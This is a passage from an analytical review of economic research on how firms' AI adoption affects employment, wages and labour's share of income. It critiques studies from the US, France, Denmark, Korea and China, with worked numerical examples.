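| Perception | −0.256 | 0.031 | −1.8 |

These effects are small. If 20 of the 85 occupation groups in the data were exposed to perception, the firm would lose about 35 of its 10,000 workers. Chen and Wang don't estimate the effect on a firm's total employment, which also depends on its other patents and on jobs that aren't exposed.

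The fall in jobs exposed to perception is less certain than every other significant result except the gain for decision-making. Its p-value is 0.031, and with seven tests a cautious researcher would want one below about 0.007. The evidence that the effect differs between functions is stronger. The gap between creativity and perception is at least 3.4 times its standard error, which is large enough to be significant even after accounting for the fact that these are the two most extreme of seven estimates. So perception patents seem to be worse for jobs than creativity patents, but they may add no jobs rather than remove them.

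This assumes the published standard errors are correct. A firm's patent count is the same for dozens of occupations in a given year, and the notes to the results don't indicate whether the standard errors account for that. If they don't, all seven results are less certain than they look.

Each function's estimate also covers a different set of jobs, so the contrast might reflect differences between jobs, such as mechanics and managers, instead of between kinds of AI. Chen and Wang ran separate regressions for each occupation group, whether exposed or not. Perception patents were associated with falling employment in many groups, and creativity and learning patents with rising employment in many. This makes differences between jobs a less likely explanation.

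A firm that fails to get a patent still has its invention and can usually go on using it. A lenient examiner gives the firm the right to stop competitors from copying it. That right could plausibly raise sales of a new product or help the firm borrow money, and either would lead to hiring. It's less obvious why it would make a firm replace more of its own mechanics. The estimates therefore measure the effect of owning an AI patent, which may differ from the effect of using the AI.

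Chen and Wang also report that engagement, learning and creativity patents lead firms to hire workers with skills that are unusual for their occupation. But the coefficient for creativity is only 0.0034, compared with 0.612 for all workers. If both use the same scale, as they appear to, about one in 180 added workers has such skills, too few to matter much.

The evidence on costs fits the idea that perception AI does existing work more cheaply. Perception patents slowed the growth of operating costs but had no detectable effect on productivity, while patents in the functions that added jobs raised productivity. However, the draft's introduction describes creativity as one of the two most common functions, but its table of company averages shows it as the rarest.

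### Automation and other inventions

An invention's function doesn't determine its purpose. The microsurgery device that Morse and Nain describe depends on perception, but it helps surgeons see better rather than replacing them.

Morse and Nain used the text of patents to separate inventions that automate work from those that don't. About 35% of the patents that build on AI relate to automation. The other 65% strongly predict growth in employment, output, profit and capital, while the automation patents have weaker and less consistent links with all four.

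This contrast is milder than the one between creativity and perception, because a weaker link is not a job loss. It may also be partly statistical, since firms have fewer automation patents than other patents, which makes any effect harder to measure. Any jobs lost may also be at the inventing firms' customers.

Morse and Nain also used the legal claims in each patent to separate new products from new processes, and found that both were associated with higher employment. Output and profits grew too, but for new processes only from the third year. Morse and Nain suggest that a better process can later make new products possible, for example when a cheaper way of making a material opens up new uses for it. If so, the usual expectation that products add jobs and processes save labour poorly predicts employment over five years.

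### What French firms use AI for

Patents can't show how the firms that buy AI use it. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) draws on an official French survey on whether firms use AI for each of seven purposes, including production, logistics, administration and marketing. It compares 232 firms that started using AI between 2017 and 2020 with 636 that didn't, and follows both groups from 2014 to 2022.

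Employment and sales were both about 5% higher after adoption, relative to the other firms. The researchers used fixed effects and accounted for changes over time within each broad industry, but they acknowledge that rising demand at the adopting firms could explain the result. Adopters averaged 108 staff, compared with 35 at the other firms, so the two groups may well have had different prospects.

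They expected employment to suffer most in occupations where AI could take over much of the work. It grew in those occupations instead, and Aghion and colleagues found no change in the mix of occupations at adopting firms. Differences appeared only when they separated the purposes:

| Occupations | Uses linked with more jobs | Uses linked with fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI could replace much of the work | Production, IT security | Administration (slightly) |
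| AI could assist with much of the work | Production, human resources | None highlighted |
| AI can do little of the work | Production | Marketing and sales |

The decline with administrative uses makes sense, because a firm needs its forms and invoices processed but can't sell more of that work. The rest of the table is nearly the reverse of what one would predict, since using AI in production should save labour and using it in marketing should bring in customers and therefore jobs.

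Perhaps cheaper production let these firms sell much more. But the study compares seven purposes across three groups of occupations, and about one of those 21 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Each comparison also relies on only some of the 232 adopters, and few firms used AI for administration. The study is a good reason to collect data on what firms use AI for, but its individual results are too fragile to show which uses add jobs.

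### Is generative AI different?

The French study and the American studies of firms that hired AI specialists mostly covered earlier kinds of AI, which recognized images, recommended products or forecast demand. Firms often had to employ engineers to build these systems. Generative AI works with language and code, which make up a large part of office work, and staff can use it without engineers. Both differences are reasons to expect fewer new jobs from generative AI.

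Older and newer studies use different measures and different firms, so comparing them is a poor test of whether the effect depends on what the AI does. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) applies the same method to both periods. Rice works at the Central Bank of Ireland and Guerrini at the European Central Bank. The latest version is a set of slides from June 2026 that revises a draft paper from March.

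They identified AI use from earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies discuss quarterly results with investors. A keyword search found possible mentions of AI in about 340,000 transcripts, and a language model then classified whether the company was using or investing in it. A freight company would count if it had deployed AI to plan its routes, but not if its managers had only called AI an exciting opportunity. The model's classifications matched human judgement on 87% of 500 test sentences.

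The data cover 13,331 companies from 2010 to 2025. A company counts as an adopter once it reports using AI in two consecutive quarters. Rice and Guerrini matched 1,296 adopters to companies that never adopted AI but were in the same sector and had similar size, finances and recent growth. The table shows the difference in yearly growth between adopters and their matches, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

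| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change | z-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.34 (0.42) | −0.69 (0.30) | −0.35 | 0.7 |
| Revenue | −1.75 (0.70) | +0.73 (0.84) | +2.48 | 2.3 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.44 (0.64) | +1.59 (0.87) | +3.03 | 2.8 |

After late 2022, employment at adopters grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than employment at matched firms. For a company with 10,000 workers, that means about 70 fewer jobs after one year than at a matched firm of the same size. Rice and Guerrini conclude that the pattern changed after ChatGPT and that AI has begun to replace labour.

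The figures don't establish that the employment estimate changed after ChatGPT. It is significant after ChatGPT and not before, but the difference between the two periods is well within the margin of error. That calculation treats the periods as independent, which is only roughly right, but the z-value of 0.7 is far below the 1.96 needed for significance. The evidence of a change is better for revenue and revenue per employee. Adopters seem to have had slower sales growth than other firms before ChatGPT and similar growth after it, with slightly slower hiring in both periods.

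The table also compares periods rather than kinds of AI. A company that adopted forecasting software in 2021 counts in the "after" column in 2023, even if it has never used generative AI. The March draft came closer to comparing kinds of AI by dividing companies by when they first reported using it. Employment growth was 0.5 points lower among those that started before 2023 and 1.7 points lower among those that started later. The difference between the two groups has a z-value of about 1.8, which is suggestive. But the draft counted a single mention of AI as adoption, and its matched companies passed the pre-trends check less clearly than those in the June version.

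### The hiring slump and other explanations

Technology companies adopt AI more than other companies do, so the slump in technology hiring that began in 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Matching companies within sectors only partly solves this problem, because sectors are broad. For example, higher interest rates may hurt a fast-growing software company that adopts AI more than the electronics maker it is matched with.

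Rice and Guerrini checked this by leaving out US technology companies. The slowdown in employment growth over the whole period shrank from 0.95 to 0.76 points and remained significant, so the technology slump doesn't account for all of it. The slides don't give the corresponding figure for the years after ChatGPT, when the slump occurred. They list interest rates, the technology correction and general cost-cutting as explanations that the check doesn't fully rule out.

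Earnings calls raise another problem because managers use them to impress investors. A company that already plans to shrink has a reason to talk about AI, since greater efficiency sounds better than weak demand. Its employment growth would slow after it mentioned AI, whether or not AI contributed to the slowdown.

The study of GitHub Copilot accounts for the slump better, so it is stronger evidence that a generative tool reduced some hiring, though only for particular technical jobs. But Kharazian and colleagues found that the American firms spending the most on generative AI grew faster.

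### Why the kinds of AI are hard to compare

Rice and Guerrini take companies' growing internal use of AI as a sign that it is replacing labour. In 2015, about 80% of the companies reporting AI used it only in products or services for customers. By the end of 2025, about 20% used it only internally and 46% did both. If internal use explained the slowdown in employment growth, the slowdown should have been largest at companies that use AI only internally. In the March draft, growth slowed by 0.9 points at those companies and by 1.3 at companies that use AI only in what they sell. The two figures are statistically indistinguishable, so they do not support the explanation.

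Applied to generative AI, Chen and Wang's patent estimates would even predict faster hiring. They link language and creativity, generative AI's main abilities, with more jobs, and perception, which earlier AI relied on heavily, with fewer. But most of the patents they studied predate generative AI, and all of them belong to companies that invent AI, so the estimates may not apply to companies that only use it.

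A fairer test would compare firms that adopted different kinds of AI in the same quarter and industry, so that interest rates and the hiring slump affected both groups. The earnings calls could make this possible, because the keywords Rice and Guerrini searched for include both "computer vision" and "ChatGPT". These could be used to separate companies that took up image recognition in 2023 from those that took up generative AI. If employment growth slowed equally in both groups, generative AI would be an unlikely cause.

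## What happens to wages and labour's share of income

Even if nobody gets a raise, a firm's average pay rises when it stops replacing its lowest-paid staff, and several studies suggest that firms using generative AI do roughly this. A finding that AI "raises wages" or "lowers wages" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose pay the researchers measured.

Average pay per worker is a firm's total pay divided by its number of workers. Economists also track the same worker's pay over time, the pay firms offer new hires, and the labour share of value added.

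All four measures can move differently in one firm. Suppose a firm employs 60 experienced people at $100,000 each and 40 juniors at $50,000 each, and has value added of $12 million. AI lets it do the same work with fewer juniors. Over a year, 12 juniors leave, and the firm hires only two replacements, at $45,000 each. Nobody who stays gets a raise.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
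| Average pay per worker | $80,000 | $83,200 | +4% |
| Pay of a junior who stays | $50,000 | $50,000 | none |
| Pay offered to a new junior | $50,000 | $45,000 | −10% |
| Labour share | 66.7% | 62.4% | −4.3 points |

Average pay rises only because the firm has fewer low-paid staff, which economists call a composition effect. A researcher who had only total pay and the number of staff from the firm's accounts would conclude that wages rose by 4%.

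The labour share equals average pay divided by value added per worker. In the example, value added per worker rises by 11% and average pay by only 4%, so the labour share falls.

### Average pay at firms that adopt AI

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* reports higher wages at European firms that use AI. Although employment did not fall, average pay could have risen because firms changed whom they employ, for example by replacing ten clerks with ten engineers. Labour productivity rose by 4%, so labour's share of income rose only if average pay rose by more than 4%. The abstract doesn't give the size of the wage increase, so we can't tell from it whether labour's share rose.

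Selection affects comparisons of pay as well as employment. Park and Shin found that Korean firms with higher average wages in 2016 were more likely to adopt AI later. They suggest these firms wanted to cut labour costs, but well-paid staff may also do more of the work that AI can help with. Alderucci and colleagues report that US firms with AI patents paid about $103,000 per employee in 2018, compared with $67,000 at all firms with patents and $40,000 at all firms, though much of that gap probably has nothing to do with AI.

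Following the same people over time avoids most of these problems. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark and ruled out that chatbots changed users' earnings by more than 2% on average.

Bonin and colleagues, who also studied Denmark, found that when firms adopted AI, employment adjusted but wages did not. The adopters had fewer recent hires than expected, and losing junior staff should raise average pay, but only slightly. If recent hires make up 30% of a firm's staff and earn 20% less than the others, a 24% fall in their number, which is the fall relative to trend at the Danish adopters, raises average pay by only about 1%. The effect could be even smaller because many of the missing workers were young graduates, who may earn nearly as much as their colleagues.

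The Danish and European results are easy to reconcile if the wage gain at European adopters is 1% or 2%, but not if it is 10%.

### Pay gaps within firms that patent AI

AI could also widen the gap between a firm's best-paid and worst-paid staff. Alderucci and colleagues tested this with US earnings records from 1997 onwards. For each firm, they divided the earnings of the worker at the 90th percentile, who earns more than 90% of colleagues, by those of the worker at the 10th percentile. If the first earns $150,000 and the second $30,000, the ratio is 5.

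Among US manufacturers, the ratio was 4.2% higher after a firm's first AI patent, which in the example would mean a rise from 5 to about 5.2. When Alderucci and colleagues compared AI patenters in all industries with similar firms that had no AI patents, the estimate was −0.5%. They conclude that inventing AI has not, so far, increased inequality within these firms.

The matched estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4.6% to +3.7%, so it is good evidence against a large increase in the gap but not against a small one. The difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance.

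The ratio doesn't capture some kinds of inequality. If a firm doubled the pay of its top 5%, which may well include its AI specialists, the earnings of the worker at the 90th percentile would stay the same, and so would the ratio. The ratio also doesn't measure gaps between firms. AI patenters pay far more than the average firm, so if they keep growing, inequality across the economy could increase even if the gap within each firm stays the same.

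### Pay for new hires

Firms rarely cut the pay of existing employees, so a fall in demand for some kinds of work should appear first in the pay they offer new hires. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, looked for this effect in Revelio Labs' records of American workers. They ranked firms by the share of work in their October 2022 jobs that generative AI could do or speed up, then compared the least exposed fifth with the rest, before and after ChatGPT's release.

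Pay for new positions fell by 4.5% at the more exposed firms relative to the least exposed, and by 7.7% in the most exposed fifth. The abstract calls the 4.5% a fall in firms' "average wage", but the figure covers only new positions. A firm's average pay for all staff would have changed much less.

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) is a retitled revision of this paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier results. It covers industries that rely heavily on office work, such as software, finance and professional services. It mainly compares more and less exposed jobs within the same firm and year, rather than comparing firms. The 2026 column below gives the gap between jobs at the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure.

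| Pay for new positions | 2025 version, between firms | 2026 version, between jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | −4.5% | −10.8% |
| Junior | −6.3% | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −5.9% | −3.2% |
| Senior | no significant change | no significant change |

These changes are relative to less exposed jobs. If pay offers rose by 10% in less exposed jobs and stayed flat in exposed ones, the method would show a fall of about 9% even though no offer was cut.

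There is decent evidence that junior pay fell relative to pay in less exposed work, but not that senior pay rose. According to the 2025 abstract, senior wages "remained stable or even increased", but the paper's results show no significant increase, and the 2026 estimate is a statistically insignificant fall of 1.8%.

The mix of new positions affects both versions. In the first, the junior share of new positions at exposed firms fell by about four percentage points, and the mid-level share rose by most of that amount. Mid-level jobs pay about 55% more than junior ones in these data, so this shift alone would raise average starting pay by nearly 2%. This helps explain why overall pay fell by 4.5%, less than either junior or mid-level pay.

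In the 2026 version, the overall fall of 10.8% is larger than the fall at any single level. The samples differ somewhat, but the most likely reason is that new positions in exposed jobs shifted towards lower levels. If so, at least three of the 10.8 percentage points come from a change in the kinds of positions firms filled, not from lower pay for the same kind of position.

### What estimated salaries do to the result

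Revelio collects actual salaries from job advertisements, visa applications and websites where people report their pay. For the other positions in its records, it estimates a salary from the job title, seniority, employer, location, time at the firm and year. The 2025 version covers about 450 million positions but draws on only 200 million actual salaries.

When Revelio has few salaries for a law firm's paralegals, for example, it relies more on what similar firms nearby pay theirs. If this firm adopts AI and cuts its pay offers by 10%, the estimated salaries will hardly change, so a study that uses them will understate the effect. According to the 2025 appendix, the estimates do smooth over changes at individual firms.

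Estimated salaries can also show a false difference in pay between firms. Suppose pay for programmers falls nationwide because of high interest rates. Revelio's estimates will then fall at every firm with many programmers, even one that still pays them as much as before. The 2025 version counts a firm as exposed if it employs many people in jobs such as programming. Its comparison of firms may therefore be largely a comparison of occupations, and it provides little evidence of how any particular firm changed its pay.

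Azar and colleagues compared Revelio's pay estimates with official payroll data and found that yearly averages from the two sources had a correlation above 0.9 from 2014 to 2024. Revelio's figures therefore follow the national trend in pay, but the study relies on differences between exposed and unexposed firms, and this comparison doesn't show whether Revelio measures those correctly.

The 2026 version handles this problem better because it also uses salaries that employers published in job advertisements. These salaries fell by 8.7% in the more exposed jobs, so Revelio's estimation can't explain the whole decline. However, employers choose whether to publish a salary, so the advertisements may not represent all new jobs.

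In the 2026 version, controlling for new workers' education, experience, sex and race barely changed the result. Azar and colleagues take this as evidence that a change in the kind of people hired doesn't explain the result. But Revelio's salary estimates don't use education or experience. If a firm starts hiring people without degrees as analysts and pays them less, Revelio may still give them the usual analyst's salary, so the check could easily miss the change.

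The same problem affects the finding that junior pay fell for workers of all ages. Revelio would estimate similar salaries for a 25-year-old and a 50-year-old who started the same junior job at the same firm. A fall in the estimated salary for that job would therefore appear in both age groups, even if only the younger worker's pay had fallen.

### Pay of existing staff in exposed jobs

Azar and colleagues also used an official survey that reports the median hourly wage of all workers in each occupation and industry, including those hired years ago. Relative to the less exposed jobs, the median wage in the more exposed jobs was down 6.7% in 2024 and 4.9% in 2025.

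Lower starting pay can't explain that much. Before ChatGPT, about 16% of workers in the Revelio data left their employer each year, so roughly 30% of staff would be new after two years. If their pay was 6% to 8% lower, average pay would fall by about 2%. Either existing staff in exposed jobs also received smaller raises, or the official-survey estimate is too large.

There is some reason to suspect the second. The direction of the result seems fairly secure, but its size depends on statistical weights that make the more and less exposed jobs more comparable. The average fall since 2023 is only about 1.3% without the weights, and nearly 7% when the weights are calculated another way.

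Smaller raises are also plausible, because people often get a raise by changing employers. Azar and colleagues found that workers in the more exposed jobs moved straight to another job less often, with the yearly rate falling by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of its earlier level. The share who left and stayed out of work did not rise significantly. An employer can keep its staff with smaller raises when they have fewer outside offers.

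These results are compatible with the Danish finding that chatbots did not change users' earnings. If pay grew more slowly for everyone in exposed occupations, comparing users with non-users would not reveal it. The American study would detect such a slowdown, but it couldn't show that firms' use of AI caused it.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs?

The American study finds lower pay in exposed jobs but no detectable change in employment. The Danish central bank's study instead finds fewer workers at firms that use AI and no change in wages.

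Both patterns could follow from lower demand for the same kind of work. A firm that wants less junior work can hire fewer juniors at the usual pay, or hire as many as before at lower pay. Firms with fixed pay scales have to hire fewer, while firms that negotiate each salary can do some of both. This could explain part of the difference between the countries, but neither study tests it.

A more basic difference is that the Danish study follows firms that use AI, while the American one follows jobs that AI could do, whether or not the employer uses it. The American result is also strongest for new hires, whose pay is only a small part of a firm's total. If starting pay fell by 8% at Danish adopters and new hires earned a tenth of total pay, average pay at those firms would fall by 0.8%, a drop researchers could easily miss. Economists could use the Danish wage register to check whether adopters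 now pay new hires less.

### Labour costs after perception patents

Chen and Wang write that AI patents in perception, the one function they linked with job losses, significantly reduce a firm's "operating and wage costs". They measured the growth of two broader categories of expenses rather than wages: total operating expenses, which include materials and rent, and selling, general and administrative expenses, which include advertising as well as office salaries.

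Going from no perception patents to one slows the growth of operating expenses by about 8.7 percentage points in the following year, using patent examiners' leniency as the instrument. Average growth in the sample is 10.6%, so a firm with average growth would see its expenses grow by only about 1.9%. The paper's own employment estimates imply that the firm would lose only a few workers in every thousand. The wages saved on those jobs could account for only a small part of the slowdown.

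In ordinary regressions without the instrument, perception patents have almost no link with either kind of expense. The firms may have grown more slowly for other reasons, or the instrument may exaggerate the effect. Either way, the result isn't evidence that AI patents lowered anyone's pay.

### The labour share in Korea and China

Park and Shin conclude that the labour share fell as Korean AI adopters became more productive, which suggests that more of the income went to the firms' owners. The evidence for this is thin. Of their 15 estimates, nine are negative and six are positive. Only two, both negative, are statistically significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance alone would produce, and neither is significant at a stricter level.

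The sizes of the estimates are also hard to believe. The estimate for the 2019 adopters after two years is −0.46, which means their labour share fell by 46 percentage points. Productivity at the same firms rose by 22 log points. If pay per worker had stayed the same, that rise would have lowered a labour share of 60% to about 48%, a fall of only 12 points.

A few unusual firms could produce such large numbers. If a firm has labour costs of 10 billion won and a bad year reduces its value added to 1 billion, its labour share is 1,000%. When business recovers, the share drops by hundreds of percentage points without any change in pay. Something like this almost certainly happened among the firms that adopted both AI and robots in 2017. Relative to similar firms, their estimated labour share was 702 percentage points below its starting level after three years and 453 points above it a year later.

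The study of Chinese listed companies linked AI patents with a higher labour share. This conflicts with the Korean result less than it seems to, because the Chinese study measured pay as a share of revenue instead of value added, and its companies invent AI, while the Korean ones use it.

A better test would divide adopters' total labour costs by their total value added, and do the same for similar non-adopters. A firm with almost no value added would then have little influence on the result. The calculation would also give large firms more weight, which makes sense when the question is how much of total income goes to workers.

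## What firm-level results say about total employment

Most firm-level estimates are differences between two groups of firms, so they don't measure how much AI changed each group. If firms that adopt AI grow faster than other firms, total employment may not have risen, because the adopters may have taken customers from firms in the comparison group, which then cut staff. Likewise, when adopters hire fewer people, other firms may hire the people they pass over.

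### How an adopter can add ten jobs while total employment falls

Suppose two printing firms share a market. Each has 100 workers, and each worker fills 1,000 orders a year. One firm adopts AI, which raises its output to 1,100 orders per worker. The firm then cuts its prices. Customers order slightly more printing in total, and many switch to the cheaper firm.

| | Workers before | Workers after | Orders before | Orders after |
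|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 100 | 110 | 100,000 | 121,000 |
| Rival | 100 | 85 | 100,000 | 85,000 |
| Total | 200 | 195 | 200,000 | 206,000 |

The adopter gains ten jobs and the rival loses 15, so total employment falls by five. It falls because orders rise by only 3% while average output per worker rises by almost 6%. A difference-in-differences study would subtract the rival's −15% from the adopter's +10% and report that AI raised employment by 25 percentage points.

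Let *a* be the percentage change that AI causes at adopters, *b* the change it causes at other firms, and *s* the adopters' share of employment. The comparison estimates *a* − *b*, but the change in total employment is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b* = *b* + *s* × (*a* − *b*).

For the printers, the total change in employment is −15 + 0.5 × 25 = −2.5%. Without knowing *b*, a researcher can't calculate the total from the firm-level estimate. Even randomly assigning AI discounts to firms wouldn't solve this, because firms that received the discount might take customers from those that didn't.

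The error can also go the other way. If the adopter shrinks to 94 workers and its rival hires the six people it no longer needs, the firm-level estimate is −12 points, but total employment hasn't changed.

### Robots and their buyers' competitors

The clearest precedent is industrial robots. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but these large firms accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. Their hours worked rose by about 11% relative to similar firms.

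The researchers then measured how much of each firm's market belonged to robot buyers. For example, a firm might make 70% of its sales in car parts, where robot buyers have 30% of the market, and the rest in garden tools, where they have 10%. Its exposure to competitors' robots would be 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%. The researchers compared firms with the same main industry but different sidelines, so a slump across the main industry can't explain the results.

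Employment was 2.5% lower at firms whose exposure to competitors' robots was 10 points higher. Acemoglu and colleagues combined this with the robot buyers' own growth to estimate the effect on industry employment of the average level of adoption, 20%:

+0.7% (growth at robot buyers) − 3.9% (losses at competitors) = −3.2%

The gain is so small because the estimate of robot buyers' growth falls to 3.5% when the researchers give large firms more weight and account for competitors' robots, and the gain is a fifth of that, or 0.7%.

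The total is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7% to just above zero if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Estimates that count every firm equally would instead imply a gain in industry employment of about 0.5%. Weighting by employment makes more sense for a question about total jobs, but the result then depends heavily on large firms.

The calculation also leaves out jobs in other industries. If robots make cars cheaper, for example, buyers have more money to spend on holidays, and hotels may hire more workers.

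These results are about robots in factories, and AI may affect competitors differently. A firm that uses AI to develop a new product may attract spending that would otherwise have gone to another industry, or create new demand. But American firms that spend heavily on AI gained almost three people each, and those gains could also have come at the expense of rivals. If a thousand rivals lost three jobs between them, that would cancel one firm's gain, but no study could detect the loss at any one rival.

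### Where the missing Danish hires went

Employment at Danish firms that adopted AI fell below its earlier trend, but Bonin and colleagues find the effect too small to show up in economy-wide employment. The shortfall occurred at small adopters, which employ too few people to change the total noticeably. If such firms had 3% of Danish workers, for instance, a 15% shortfall would lower national employment by only 0.45%, even if none of the people they would otherwise have employed found another job.

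Industries more exposed to AI lost employment relative to others, but AI adoption accounts for only about a quarter of this gap. The rest arises because exposed industries contain more firms that were shrinking, whether or not they adopted AI.

In an invented example of the decomposition, adopters employ a tenth of the workers in an exposed industry and end up 13% below trend, while the other firms end up 3% below. The industry as a whole is then 0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 3 = 4% below trend. Another industry, with no adopters, stays on trend, so the gap between the two industries is 4 points. If the adopters had also ended up 3% below trend, the gap would still have been 3 points, so adoption accounts for 1 of the 4 points.

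This quarter does not measure AI's share of the job losses, because AI can also reduce employment at firms that don't use it. A translation agency that uses no AI loses work when its clients start using chatbots, and it shrinks when it loses customers to a rival with AI. The decomposition would count both losses among the other three quarters. The quarter may also be too high as an estimate of AI's effect, since adoption may not have caused the adopters' shortfall.

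In their June slides, Bonin and colleagues report that employment grew at firms that never adopted AI. They suggest that AI is spreading slowly enough relative to normal job turnover that workers "are simply employed elsewhere". If non-adopters hired some of the people adopters would otherwise have hired, the firm-level estimate overstates the adopters' own decline, as it did for the printer that shrank to 94 workers.

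Signe Krogstrup of the Danish central bank drew a similar conclusion in September, Xinhua reported. This conclusion is an inference from the lack of any clear effect on total employment, because nobody can identify the people a firm would have hired without AI. Krogstrup also said total employment could still fall, or could rise if AI leads to new businesses and kinds of work.

### Young workers in American payrolls

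US payroll data show no economy-wide displacement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, which together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. A fixed set of firms leaves out those that closed and tends to grow faster than the economy, so the 6% is not a national growth rate.

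The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Occupations of workers aged 22 to 25 | Share of the group's jobs in November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Contribution to the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% | +4 points |
| All | 100% | −2% | −2 points |

The first two changes together produce the 19% shortfall in exposed occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Part of this gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. Some of the young people who took jobs in less exposed occupations might otherwise have become programmers or accountants. Each such person widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the other.

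The decline is also small relative to total employment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so an 11% fall in 57% of their jobs amounts to at most about 0.6% of all jobs. New graduates could therefore face a serious problem while total employment holds steady.

The size of the national gap is less clear. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, the difference was only 2 points and could easily be zero. The two sources give very similar estimates for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration.

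Changes in the survey's weights may explain some of the discrepancy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that young workers may have moved to firms outside the sample, which contains few very small businesses. If so, the 19% figure overstates the national gap.

AI is also not the only possible cause. Relative employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, but roughly 13 of those points reversed a pandemic boom. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap since November 2022 between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9. Something else, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, may have hurt the market for graduates. But AI may also be especially good at work people learn to do in college, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

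### What controls for firm-level shocks remove

Young people in exposed jobs may be concentrated at firms that were struggling for reasons other than AI, such as high interest rates. To address this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm. Besides the usual fixed effects for lasting differences, they included one for each firm in each month, which removes the effect of anything that changes employment in all of the firm's jobs by the same proportion.

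Suppose a firm loses a big contract and cuts its young staff by 10% in jobs less exposed to AI and by 20% in more exposed jobs. The firm-by-month control removes the 10% fall common to both groups, leaving an 11% relative decline in the more exposed jobs (0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89).

With these controls, the estimates still point to a decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but their precision varies with the sample. They were also sensitive to improvements in how the researchers assigned workers to occupations. The headline figure in an earlier version of the paper was a within-firm estimate of 16%, while the current figure of 19% is a simple comparison without these controls.

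Even the within-firm comparison doesn't measure the effect of a firm's own AI use, because exposure is assigned to jobs, not firms. If a firm that uses AI and a firm that doesn't both cut exposed junior jobs by 11% relative to other jobs, the estimate is −11%. If adopting AI leads a firm to increase employment in every job by 5%, the control for firm-level shocks removes that growth. A nationwide fall in demand for programmers would remain in the estimate, whatever caused it, because it affects exposed jobs at every firm.

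ADP's data don't identify the firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't match the firms to records of AI adoption. They found that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell most in the states that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the most relative to their workforce. But those states may also have more of the technology companies that overhired during the pandemic.

### Did exposed jobs shrink faster in industries that use AI?

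In *AI and the US labour market*, Moder and Pommer (2026) of the European Central Bank also judge that AI has had little effect on total US employment so far. But they find that it has shifted jobs between occupations, widening the gap in employment growth from 2019 to 2025 between occupations AI could replace and those it couldn't.

That period begins three years before ChatGPT, and exposed occupations were already growing more slowly before the period began. *Execution and Evaluation* reports that from 2016 to 2019, white-collar occupations that scored 0.1 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of AI exposure grew about 0.6% a year more slowly. From 2022 to 2025 the gap was 0.9% a year, which is not significantly different from the earlier gap.

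To separate AI from these older trends, the paper compares the same occupation across industries, such as bookkeepers in insurance and bookkeepers in construction. It focuses on "execution-heavy" white-collar occupations, where people mostly produce drafts, calculations or records rather than judge whether they are correct. If AI replaces this work, these occupations should have shrunk faster in industries that use more AI. Comparing industries rather than firms also cancels out jobs that move between rivals in the same industry.

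The table shows the extra yearly growth, in percent, of an occupation that is one standard deviation more execution-heavy, in an industry with AI use one standard deviation higher.

| Measure of AI use | 2016–2019 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists' share of staff in 2016, 198 industries | +0.13 | −0.07 |
| Share of firms using AI in 2017, 19 broad sectors | −0.60 | −0.50 |

Only the −0.50 estimate is statistically significant. It is weak evidence of an effect of generative AI, since the estimate for the earlier period is about as large, though much less precise. The −0.50 estimate also turns positive when the analysis accounts for other software use.

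The 198 industries show no sign of a link between AI use and employment in these occupations. The estimate for 2022 to 2025 is precise enough to rule out a decline of more than about 0.3% a year, roughly a third of the national difference in growth associated with execution-heavy work. The measure of AI use is crude, because 158 of the industries had no recorded AI specialists in 2016, but survey data on actual AI use in 2025 and 2026 give a similar result.

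AI could still have affected jobs in ways this test would miss. Because the test controls for each industry's overall growth, it would not detect jobs that AI added or removed in equal proportion across an industry's occupations. It also combines workers of all ages, so a loss confined to people in their early twenties could be too small to detect. The result therefore doesn't contradict the payroll data.
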